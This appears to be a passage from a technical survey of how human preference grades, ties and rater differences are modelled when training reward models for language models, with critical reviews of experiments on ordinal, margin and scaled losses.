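$$\text{score} = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j$$

The offset β is high for lenient raters, and the slope α is high for raters who spread their scores widely. Because estimates from a few scores are unreliable, Raj pulled each rater's two numbers towards the average, most strongly for raters with little data. Compared with using one line for all raters, this reduced the typical prediction error from 25.52 points to 23.33, or by 8.58%. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.46%, and correcting only the slopes by 0.74%. Most of what the method could correct was therefore differences in leniency. But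 the squared error fell by only 16%, so most of the error had other causes.

The correction needs at least five scores per rater, and with about three it made predictions worse. It also increased the error for 28.1% of raters. Demographic information cannot replace a rater's individual history, because only gender, of the six characteristics tested, was reliably related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

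When its slope is positive, the correction keeps each rater's scores in the same order, so it doesn't change which response the model expects a rater to prefer. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%. A formula that had worked well on the numerical scores predicted that the error would fall by 17.96% on MultiPref, a dataset of graded comparisons, but it fell by only 0.47%. Raj attributes this gap to the method's assumption that differences are normally distributed, which doesn't hold for ordered categories. Thresholds for each rater are the natural alternative for such labels.

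Different thresholds for calling a tie could also explain some disagreements about direction. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same answer in 44.0% of cases and preferred opposite ideas in 10.0%. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other did not. A model could treat the person who called more ties as having a wider tie band. But the low rate of contradiction is not strong evidence of a shared standard, because two people who answered at random and called 55% of pairs ties would also contradict each other 10% of the time and agree 40% of the time.

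A scale can also have levels that raters hardly use. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) first graded questions about scientific papers from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. A quarter of the way through, over 85% of the grades were 1s or 5s, and they switched to yes/no labels. The researchers did the grading themselves, so unfamiliarity with the criteria is unlikely to explain why they rarely used the middle grades.

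A cumulative model can fit such a pile-up by placing the thresholds close together. If raters' impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the middle three grades are centred on the mean, those grades must together span only about 0.75 to receive 15% of the answers. The questions may also have differed greatly in quality. In the later yes/no labels, 54% of questions written by human reviewers passed for effort, compared with 2% of those written by the language model Qwen2.5-32B. The middle grades might have been more useful if the questions had varied less in quality.

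### When raters need another answer

In arena-style voting, members of the public put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. The organisers then rank the models with chess-style rating systems, which treat a draw as evidence that the players are equal and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three such datasets with about 160,000 comparisons in total, of which 30–40% were draws.

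Tang and colleagues tested this by skipping the updates after draws. Although the systems still had to predict draws, their accuracy improved by 0.5–3.0% in relative terms. Skipping updates after the same number of randomly chosen battles made no difference. The gains are small (for one system on one dataset, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%), but if draws indicated equality, updating on them should have improved predictions.

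GPT-4.1 then graded 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The difference between the models' ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw, except in the tenth of battles with the widest differences, where draws were 4–11% less likely.

This is a problem for a single score per AI model, but less of one for a reward model, which scores each response separately. Two AI models of unequal ability can both answer an easy question perfectly, which leaves no gap between their responses. A threshold model also partly predicts the weak link between draws and ratings. On the usual scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, if equally rated AI models draw 35% of the time under Rao and Kupper's model, those 100 points apart should draw 33% of the time and those 200 points apart 26%.

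Even so, a single threshold for all ties doesn't seem to be enough. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that Rao and Kupper's model with a single tie parameter predicted wins reasonably well but ties less accurately. A version that let the tendency to tie vary between pairs of models closely matched both wins and ties.

Draws also combine two verdicts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports them separately, with ordinary ties making up 18.7% of votes and "both are bad" making up 17.0%. Two excellent answers can have a quality gap of zero, as can two useless ones, so thresholds on the gap can't distinguish these verdicts. Raters need to judge separately whether either answer is acceptable, based on absolute quality.

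An item response tree could first model whether voters consider both responses bad, and compare the responses only if at least one passes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) instead keeps everything on one scale by adding an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero to Rao and Kupper's model, so that "both bad" becomes more likely when both real scores are low. Adding ten to every score would then change the predictions, unlike in the Bradley–Terry model, and a high score means that an AI model is good, not merely better than its rivals. One scale is enough if "bad" means low on the same quality that decides the comparison. If voters choose "both bad" for answers that are well written but unsafe, that decision needs its own trait.

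Raters' standard for "bad" may also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studies a rise in "both are bad" votes and attributes to the voters any part of it that measured changes in prompts, models and interface don't explain. An unmeasured change, such as an undetected increase in the difficulty of questions, would therefore look like pickier voters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, but they have not yet tested this.

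Another missing answer is "I can't judge". *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports repeatedly encountering pairs that even trained annotators could not confidently decide. When the interface forces a choice, a rater in this position will probably pick "slightly better", and the label then looks like evidence of a small difference in quality. A separate option would distinguish raters who are unsure from those who think the responses are nearly equal. The probability of choosing it should depend on how clear the task is and what the rater knows, as well as on the quality of the responses. Developers would also have to keep these answers, whereas in HelpSteer3 one person's "neither response is valid" removes everyone else's label.

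### When one trait is not enough

A rater's thresholds, however unusual, can't explain why the same person gives the same item very different scores or reverses the order of two items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for both kinds of inconsistency in existing data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person scored an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

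Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They report that content strongly predicted the category, and they classified every inconsistency about generic content as a non-attitude. But they defined non-attitudes partly as responses to content that gives no basis for a preference, so this result follows from the definition.

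Their larger test uses PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI, rather than its answers, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, yet people rated the less harmful one more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

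A noise term can account for some of this, but normally distributed noise of a constant size doesn't fit. If it were large enough to put 16.7% of differences above 30 points, only 51% would be within 15 points, compared with 70.8% in the data. Most ratings were steadier than constant noise implies, and a minority were much more erratic. A model could give each rater a separate noise level, or include a chance that any answer is random.

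Ghafouri and colleagues object that such models place having no opinion and having a weak one on the same scale. They also found that people with above-median inconsistency rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful on average, and that excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come partly from the scale itself, because a person who gives nearly every prompt a score close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Excluding inconsistent raters could then simply favour severe ones.

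Raters can agree closely on some tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Their actual scores agreed just as closely, so they differed little in severity. How far raters share one trait depends on the task, the instructions and the people.

Agreement is much lower on open-ended requests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed unfiltered labels from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. For HelpSteer2, the paper treated the difference between each person's two helpfulness scores as a preference. It counted a pair as diverging if people preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs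 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one person who significantly preferred it.

Noise alone could produce about as many strong clashes as MultiPref contains, so such clashes don't by themselves refute a one-trait model. In the earlier five-grade example, with thresholds at ±0.5 and ±2, if four raters share a reward gap of 1, at least one will say "A much better" and at least one will say "B much better" 11% of the time.

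Three of the researchers examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes of the disagreements. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Personal taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
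| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |

The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, and their own labels agreed only moderately (κ of about 0.6), but most of the causes are things two careful people can disagree about. If someone asks an AI to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one response might describe the database in the first person and another might imitate its command prompt. Raters have no shared scale on which one of these is higher. A rater who misses a false statement, however, is wrong by a standard that others would accept, and more careful raters or more labels can help with such errors.

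Votes without grades can also fail to fit a single scale. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that arena votes between related AI models depart from Luce's axiom, the principle behind giving each option one score. Accounting for shared lineage improved predictions only slightly. In one test, it reduced the average loss per vote by 0.001 overall and by 0.007 for votes between related models.

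A developer can separate plural preferences from noise by checking whether each rater's disagreements follow a pattern. Under a one-trait model, a rater who goes against the majority by choosing the shorter response in one pair is no more likely to do so in the next. If some raters consistently choose the shorter response and others the longer one, length is a second trait, and adjusting thresholds will not give both groups the same reward. This test requires rater identifiers and many labels per rater, which are lost when a dataset keeps only an average for each pair.

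## What reward-model training experiments show

If a rating model describes graded labels well, training on its likelihood should produce a better reward model from the same data. Researchers usually test this on benchmarks of response pairs, each with a known better response, by counting how often the reward model scores that response higher. These benchmarks don't measure how well the reward model predicts the size of the difference. Training on preference strength can therefore improve benchmark accuracy only indirectly, by helping the reward model rank new responses.

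### Early gains from margins and weights

For *Llama 2*, Meta compared helpfulness reward models trained with no margin, a small margin and a large margin. The margin raised accuracy on pairs where one response was clearly better, and the large margin raised it more. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes. The accuracy gain came on pairs where the reward model was already most accurate, and Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3.

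Wang and colleagues compared three losses on HelpSteer2 and measured accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark. They trained some reward models from scratch and started others from a model already trained to predict helpfulness scores.

| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

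In training from scratch, the scaled loss raised the score by 1.2 points, while the margin loss did not improve it. The helpfulness model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, and only the scaled loss improved on that score. Most of the from-scratch gain came from the two lowest-scoring categories, which rose by about 3 points each, while the highest-scoring category fell by 2.

Lambert reports that most other developers still reduce each grade to a chosen and a rejected response, and that no standard way of using the strength of preference has emerged.

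### Six losses on the same data

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained 36 reward models, one for each combination of three base models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters), two datasets (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and six losses. Three of the losses come from the cumulative model: ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, ordered logit with free thresholds, and the all-threshold loss with free thresholds. The others are the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The table gives each reward model's overall accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and to style.

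| Benchmark, data, base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit, symmetric | Ordered logit, free | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | **0.843** | 0.809 | 0.820 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.749 | **0.800** | 0.694 | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.783 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | **0.807** | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.792 |
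| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | **0.807** | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.727 | **0.756** | 0.699 | 0.749 | 0.704 | 0.687 |
| RewardBench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | **0.764** | 0.685 | 0.674 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.651 | 0.616 | **0.658** |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.607 | 0.630 | 0.535 | **0.647** | 0.580 | 0.601 |
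| RM-Bench, HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.625 | 0.605 | 0.627 | **0.637** | 0.573 | 0.614 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.650 | 0.673 | 0.671 | **0.676** | 0.666 | 0.648 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Mistral | **0.620** | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.601 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| RM-Bench, HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.609 | 0.607 | 0.587 | **0.615** | 0.563 | 0.553 |
| Average of the twelve | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.668 | **0.711** | 0.676 | 0.680 |

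The symmetric ordered logit ranks first in 7 of the 12 rows. With Llama on HelpSteer2, it scores 0.843 on RewardBench, against 0.802 for the margin loss, but with Llama on HelpSteer3 it beats the soft-label loss by only 0.002. With Mistral, it scores below the scaled loss on RewardBench with either training dataset. With Zephyr on HelpSteer2, it ties for last on RewardBench, 0.039 behind the soft-label loss.

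One of the three cumulative losses leads the scaled loss by about 0.02 on average. The other two have lower averages than both the margin loss and the scaled loss, so the table favours only one version of the cumulative model over hand-chosen margins and weights.

Chance could account for much of the pattern. Afsharrad and colleagues trained each reward model with a single random seed, and the 12 rows come from only six trained models per loss. The order of the older losses is also unstable. On RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, the margin loss scores 0.045 higher than the scaled loss with Llama but 0.051 lower with Mistral. The paper also gives two different RM-Bench scores on the hard items for the symmetric Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, 0.487 in one table and 0.418 in another. On mathematics and code, nearly every RM-Bench score lies between 0.48 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance,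 so these categories hardly test the losses.

The comparison leaves out the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so it can't show how much any of the six losses benefits from using preference strength. The cumulative losses also used more of the data. Of HelpSteer2's 8,677 training pairs, 1,911 have a grade of 0. An ordered-logit loss treats these pairs as evidence of a small gap, while a loss multiplied by strength gives them no weight.

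### Predicting the grade itself

A cumulative model can also predict which grade a pair will get. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 HelpSteer2 pairs graded on seven levels. For comparison, they froze reward models trained with the older losses and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps.

| Method | Exact level | Within one | Within two | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, thresholds trained jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
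| Soft label, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that thresholds fitted after training can't recover what joint training learns. But the comparison methods do suspiciously badly. If 22% of the test pairs have a grade of 0, as in the training data, always guessing 0 would be exactly right more often than any of them. Its average error would be at most 2.34 levels, which is lower than the scaled loss's.

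The likely cause is that the researchers fitted the added thresholds to the same pairs the reward models had trained on for five epochs (passes through the data). Reward gaps can be much larger and more accurate on training pairs than on new ones, so thresholds fitted to the training pairs may not suit new pairs. The scaled model's exact accuracy was 27.2% on the training pairs. Fitting the thresholds to pairs held out of training would be a fairer test.

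The jointly trained model also overfits. Its exact accuracy falls from 60.2% on the training pairs to 29.7% on the test pairs. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and was within one level about 85% of the time. It has learned something about preference strength, but it predicts individual grades only roughly.

### When every label moves by one level

In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the HelpSteer2 training labels and retrained the symmetric model. One kind of corruption, which they call a systematic shift, is meant to represent raters who consistently overestimate or underestimate strength. RewardBench accuracy was 0.843 with clean labels and 0.846 when the shift affected every label. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb the error.

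However, the experiment shifts labels at random, moving each affected label up or down one level with equal probability, except that labels at the ends of the scale can't move outward. It doesn't test systematic shifts. A rater who always exaggerates would move every label away from 0, and thresholds could compensate by moving closer together. If every label instead moved one step towards the same response, free thresholds could adjust, but symmetric ones could not, because they must stay centred on zero.

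The corruption also leaves the direction of most labels intact. It moves each label one step along the scale, except that a "much better" may stay where it is. A "slightly better" can therefore become 0, and a 0 becomes a slight preference for one side at random, but no preference changes sides. Since RewardBench tests only direction, a loss that ignored strength might have been equally robust to the corruption.

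Much of the strength information also survives the corruption, so we can't conclude that strength adds nothing. A pair that began as "much better" still has a higher average grade than one that began as "slightly better". A sharper test would keep each label's direction and shuffle the strengths among the pairs. Strength would add little to ranking if accuracy stayed the same, but a drop would mean the thresholds were extracting something useful from it.

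In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues did destroy information about which response was preferred, by replacing labels with random ones. With half the labels replaced, about 21% of preferences favored the wrong response, and RewardBench accuracy fell to 0.757. With all of them replaced, it fell to 0.532. These results fit the view that accuracy on this benchmark depends mostly on the direction of the preferences.

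The shifted runs also indicate how much accuracy varies by chance. Accuracy was 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846 when the shift affected 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels. More corruption should not improve accuracy, so the rise of 0.038 from 75% to 100% is probably due to chance. That rise is larger than most of the symmetric model's leads in the main comparison.

### Whether smaller error margins mean safer errors

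Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric ordered logit with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, using Llama and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the ordered logit ranked 282 wrongly. The average error margin, which is how much higher a model scores the worse response in the pairs it ranks wrongly, fell by 87%, from 3.827 to 0.501. The researchers argue that the ordered logit's mistakes are therefore less dangerous in reinforcement learning, where a confident error could misdirect the language model's training.

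The two averages are effectively on different scales. The cumulative model's training penalises large thresholds, which Afsharrad and colleagues explain also limits the rewards. They mention no such limit for the Bradley–Terry model, whose reward gaps can keep growing as training continues. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry rewards by 7.6 would reduce that model's average error margin to 0.501 without changing any rankings.

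Judging by the largest errors, scale seems to explain nearly the whole difference. These errors reach about 20 for the Bradley–Terry model and about 2.5 for the cumulative one, and dividing the 20 by 7.6 gives 2.6. By these two measures, the errors have much the same distribution once the rewards are on a common scale. Comparing error margins with the margins on correctly ranked pairs would settle whether scale explains the difference.

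The scale of the rewards matters if a developer interprets them as probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 3.827 implies 98% confidence, which is far too high for a wrong answer. The developer can correct this by dividing the rewards by a constant estimated from held-out labels. In reinforcement learning, the developer can make the same adjustment by changing the strength of the penalty for departing from the original language model.

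The fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale. It is this paper's only direct evidence that training on grades beats training on binary labels, though it comes from one base model and one dataset.

### Why symmetric thresholds do better

The symmetric ordered logit beats the version with free thresholds in 10 of the 12 rows, by 0.035 on average. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric, in line with their theorem. They also mention the statistical advantage of having fewer parameters, since the symmetric version has three thresholds and the free version has six.

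Raters who treat the two positions alike wouldn't produce so large a difference, because the free thresholds should then end up nearly symmetric and the two versions should perform about equally well. The free version should do better when raters treat the positions differently.

Ordinary overfitting is also a weak explanation, since the thresholds add only three parameters to a model with billions, and thousands of labels are available to estimate them. The benchmarks compare only the rewards, so the thresholds can affect accuracy only through their influence on training.

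The way the thresholds are learned may matter more. The free version sets the lowest threshold first and adds a positive step to get each later one, so adjusting the lowest moves all six. The symmetric version sets thresholds outward from a centre fixed at zero. Afsharrad and colleagues observed that thresholds jumped between stable phases during training and that rewards became unreliable during the jumps. A moving centre could make this worse, although they didn't test that.

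Afsharrad and colleagues don't report the free thresholds, which would be better evidence about raters than benchmark scores are. Thresholds that mirrored each other around zero would support symmetry, while a common shift would indicate a position bias.

The all-threshold loss averages 0.680, and the ordered logit with free thresholds averages 0.676. The choice between these two cumulative losses therefore made little difference when both had free thresholds, and the symmetry constraint mattered more than the loss.

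### Simulated grades and simulated ties

Liu and colleagues compared coarser and finer labels, using simulated rather than human grades. An existing 27-billion-parameter reward model scored both responses in each pair from a dataset of about 80,000 pairs. They converted the score gap into a probability that the first response is better, and generated labels with that probability as their average. They trained two small models five times with each kind of label, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

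| Label | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Yes/no | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On pairs from the same dataset, the differences between two, three and five levels are no larger than the variation between runs. On RewardBench, moving from two levels to three adds about 3.5 points, and moving from three to five adds less than one point.

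The way the labels were simulated partly explains the large first step. When the large model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, a yes/no label favours B one time in five, but a three-level label for A is always "better" or "same", so adding the middle option removes every reversed label. Human raters with a middle option still sometimes prefer the worse response, so the gain from real labels would probably be smaller.

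A second reason for caution is that the model that supplied the probabilities ranked first on RewardBench at the time. Finer labels transfer more of its judgement to the small models, much as in knowledge distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The experiment therefore supports Liu and colleagues' theory only for labels that are accurate on average.

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the total at 32,768 pairs. On held-out pairs, ties improved accuracy by up to 1.2 points for Llama and 1.7 for Gemma. On RewardBench the results were mixed:

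| Share of ties | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

A model trained only on ties can fit the data by giving every response the same reward. When 75% of the pairs are ties, only 8,192 pairs have a preferred response, yet accuracy hardly changes. Either the ties make up for the missing preferences, or 8,192 preferences were nearly enough on their own. Training a model on only those 8,192 pairs would distinguish the two explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include such a model.

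Ties had a clearer effect on the size of the gaps. Liu and colleagues used a loss (lower is better) to measure how far the small models' predicted probabilities were from the large model's. With 25% ties, the loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. A model trained without ties learns that one response always wins, and becomes overconfident. Ties give it examples of small gaps, even if they do little to improve its ranking of responses.

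### Stated strength against agreement between raters

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, used human grades and repeated each training run with 30 different seeds. Their method sorts each rater's comparisons separately by strength and trains the reward model to reproduce that order, without interpreting "much better" as any particular gap. A rater who says "much better" too readily therefore does no harm.

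For two comparisons by the same rater, let s₁ be the chosen response's lead in the one with the stronger preference, and s₂ its lead in the other. The method maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The first factor is the chance that the stronger comparison ranks first, and the second is the chance that the weaker one ranks above an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. With a lead of 2 in the stronger comparison and 0.5 in the weaker one, the loss is 0.78. Swapping the leads raises it to 1.93. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.60 in both cases because it doesn't depend on which preference was stronger. With only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

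Kaufmann and colleagues tested several measures of preference strength on MultiPref, where four annotators from a pool of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair. Annotators also stated whether each preference was slight or clear. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, ranking by stated strength gained 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Ranking by how much the four annotators agreed gained 3.0 points and matched Bradley–Terry's final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by response time performed poorly.

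Kaufmann and colleagues offer two reasons for the weak result. People's reports of their own preference strength are noisy, and the method can rank two comparisons only if their strengths differ, so using two levels unevenly limits the number of rankings. Agreement also has the advantage of combining four people's judgements, while a single grade reflects only one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer who can afford only one label per pair should stop asking for preference strength.

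In a control that ranked comparisons in a random order, the ranking loss still beat the main Bradley–Terry model, which trained for three epochs, on held-out MultiPref pairs. The ranking loss seems to reduce overfitting even when the strengths carry no information. On RewardBench 2, however, only informative strengths helped. Without such a control, researchers can't tell whether a gain from a loss that uses grades comes from the grades or from the form of the loss.

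### Margins when training the language model directly

Khorasani and colleagues tested preference strength in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO computes a response's implicit reward from how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model. On HelpSteer3, they added margins that grow with preference strength. They also trained a network to estimate a scale for each prompt, so that the loss is less sensitive on some prompts than on others. Their strongest method also divides each response's implicit reward by its length.

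The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. A reward model determined which response won. The 95% intervals are about 3.5 percentage points on either side, and they account for variation across prompts but not across random seeds.

| Method | Uses strength | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin for each strength | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
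| ODPO, a similar margin method | Yes | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| MMPO, soft labels | Yes | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| SimPO, length-averaged | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margin and prompt scale | Yes | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Margin, prompt scale and length | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Margins alone had no detectable effect on the smaller model and helped the larger one modestly. The soft-label method did worse than ordinary DPO with the 8B model. Its targets for the three strengths are 0.90, 0.988 and 0.999, which correspond to evenly spaced gaps of 2.2, 4.4 and 6.6. Although SimPO ignores strength, it beat every method except the full one with the 8B model.

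Much of the full method's success comes from the prompt scale. When the researchers gave every prompt the same scale but kept the margins and the length correction, the 8B model's win rate fell from 65.3% to 56.6%. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the full method won 21.6% of comparisons against reference answers after an adjustment for length. The version with a constant scale won 17.8%, and ordinary DPO won 16.4%. None of these comparisons tests the full method without the margins, so they don't show how much strength contributes to it.

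If the scale measures the noise in judgements on each prompt, these results are evidence against the usual cumulative model, which assumes equal noise everywhere. But Khorasani and colleagues warn that the scale may reflect other things, such as task difficulty or errors in the auxiliary models used to estimate it. Those models also need extra training, so the full method uses more computation than the others. The wins over DPO are still large for both model sizes.

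### A reward model that outputs a grade

Graded labels and graded outputs are separate choices. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model mainly on binary comparisons, but it gives each response a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. These are computed from the language model's probabilities of writing each digit. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the chosen response gets the higher grade when the two responses' grades are drawn independently.

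Suppose there are only three grades. From lowest to highest, the chosen response has probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The chosen response gets the higher grade with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, and the two tie with probability 0.26. The loss treats a tie as a failure, so training pushes the two sets of probabilities apart.

With a 32-billion-parameter base model, this loss beat the Bradley–Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points on four benchmarks. The experiment used no graded labels, so it does not show whether collecting grades is useful.

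Chen and colleagues then added labels of good, normal or bad for individual responses, and trained the model to place good responses in grades 7 to 9, normal ones in 4 to 6 and bad ones in 1 to 3. They tested this on role-playing conversations. Each score is an average of the model's accuracy on pairs and three measures of how well it picks out the best and worst of several responses.

| Method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
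|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Graded output | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Graded output and quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Quality labels added 1.1 and 2.1 points to the graded-output model. On general benchmarks, they changed the overall score by between −0.3 and +0.7, depending on model size. The labels in those tests came from an AI model, with only simple corrections by people, and Chen and colleagues suspect that labeling errors limited the benefit. Grades of single responses can therefore help a reward model learn from comparisons, but the benefit depends on the quality of the grades.

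### Which families have been tested

Of the three classic families, only the cumulative model has been tested in these experiments as a likelihood for human grades. Afsharrad and colleagues tested it with the ordered-logit loss and the related all-threshold loss. CORAL, a method for predicting ordered categories with neural networks, has essentially the same structure as the all-threshold loss. Both use one shared score, a threshold for each split, and a sum of binary losses.

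None of these experiments trains a reward model with an adjacent-categories likelihood, such as the partial credit model's. Chen and colleagues' model has a similar form, since both models give every grade a weight and divide by the total. But their model can give the nine grades any probabilities, while the partial credit model derives all the weights from one latent trait and a set of thresholds. A developer could test part of the adjacent-categories likelihood by changing one line of code to move the strength in the scaled loss inside the logistic function.

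These experiments don't test the sequential model either. CORN, a relative of CORAL, could be used to train it, because CORN learns each split only from examples that passed the previous one. A tree that first models which response is preferred and then how strongly would suit graded comparisons better, but none of the experiments trains a reward model that way.
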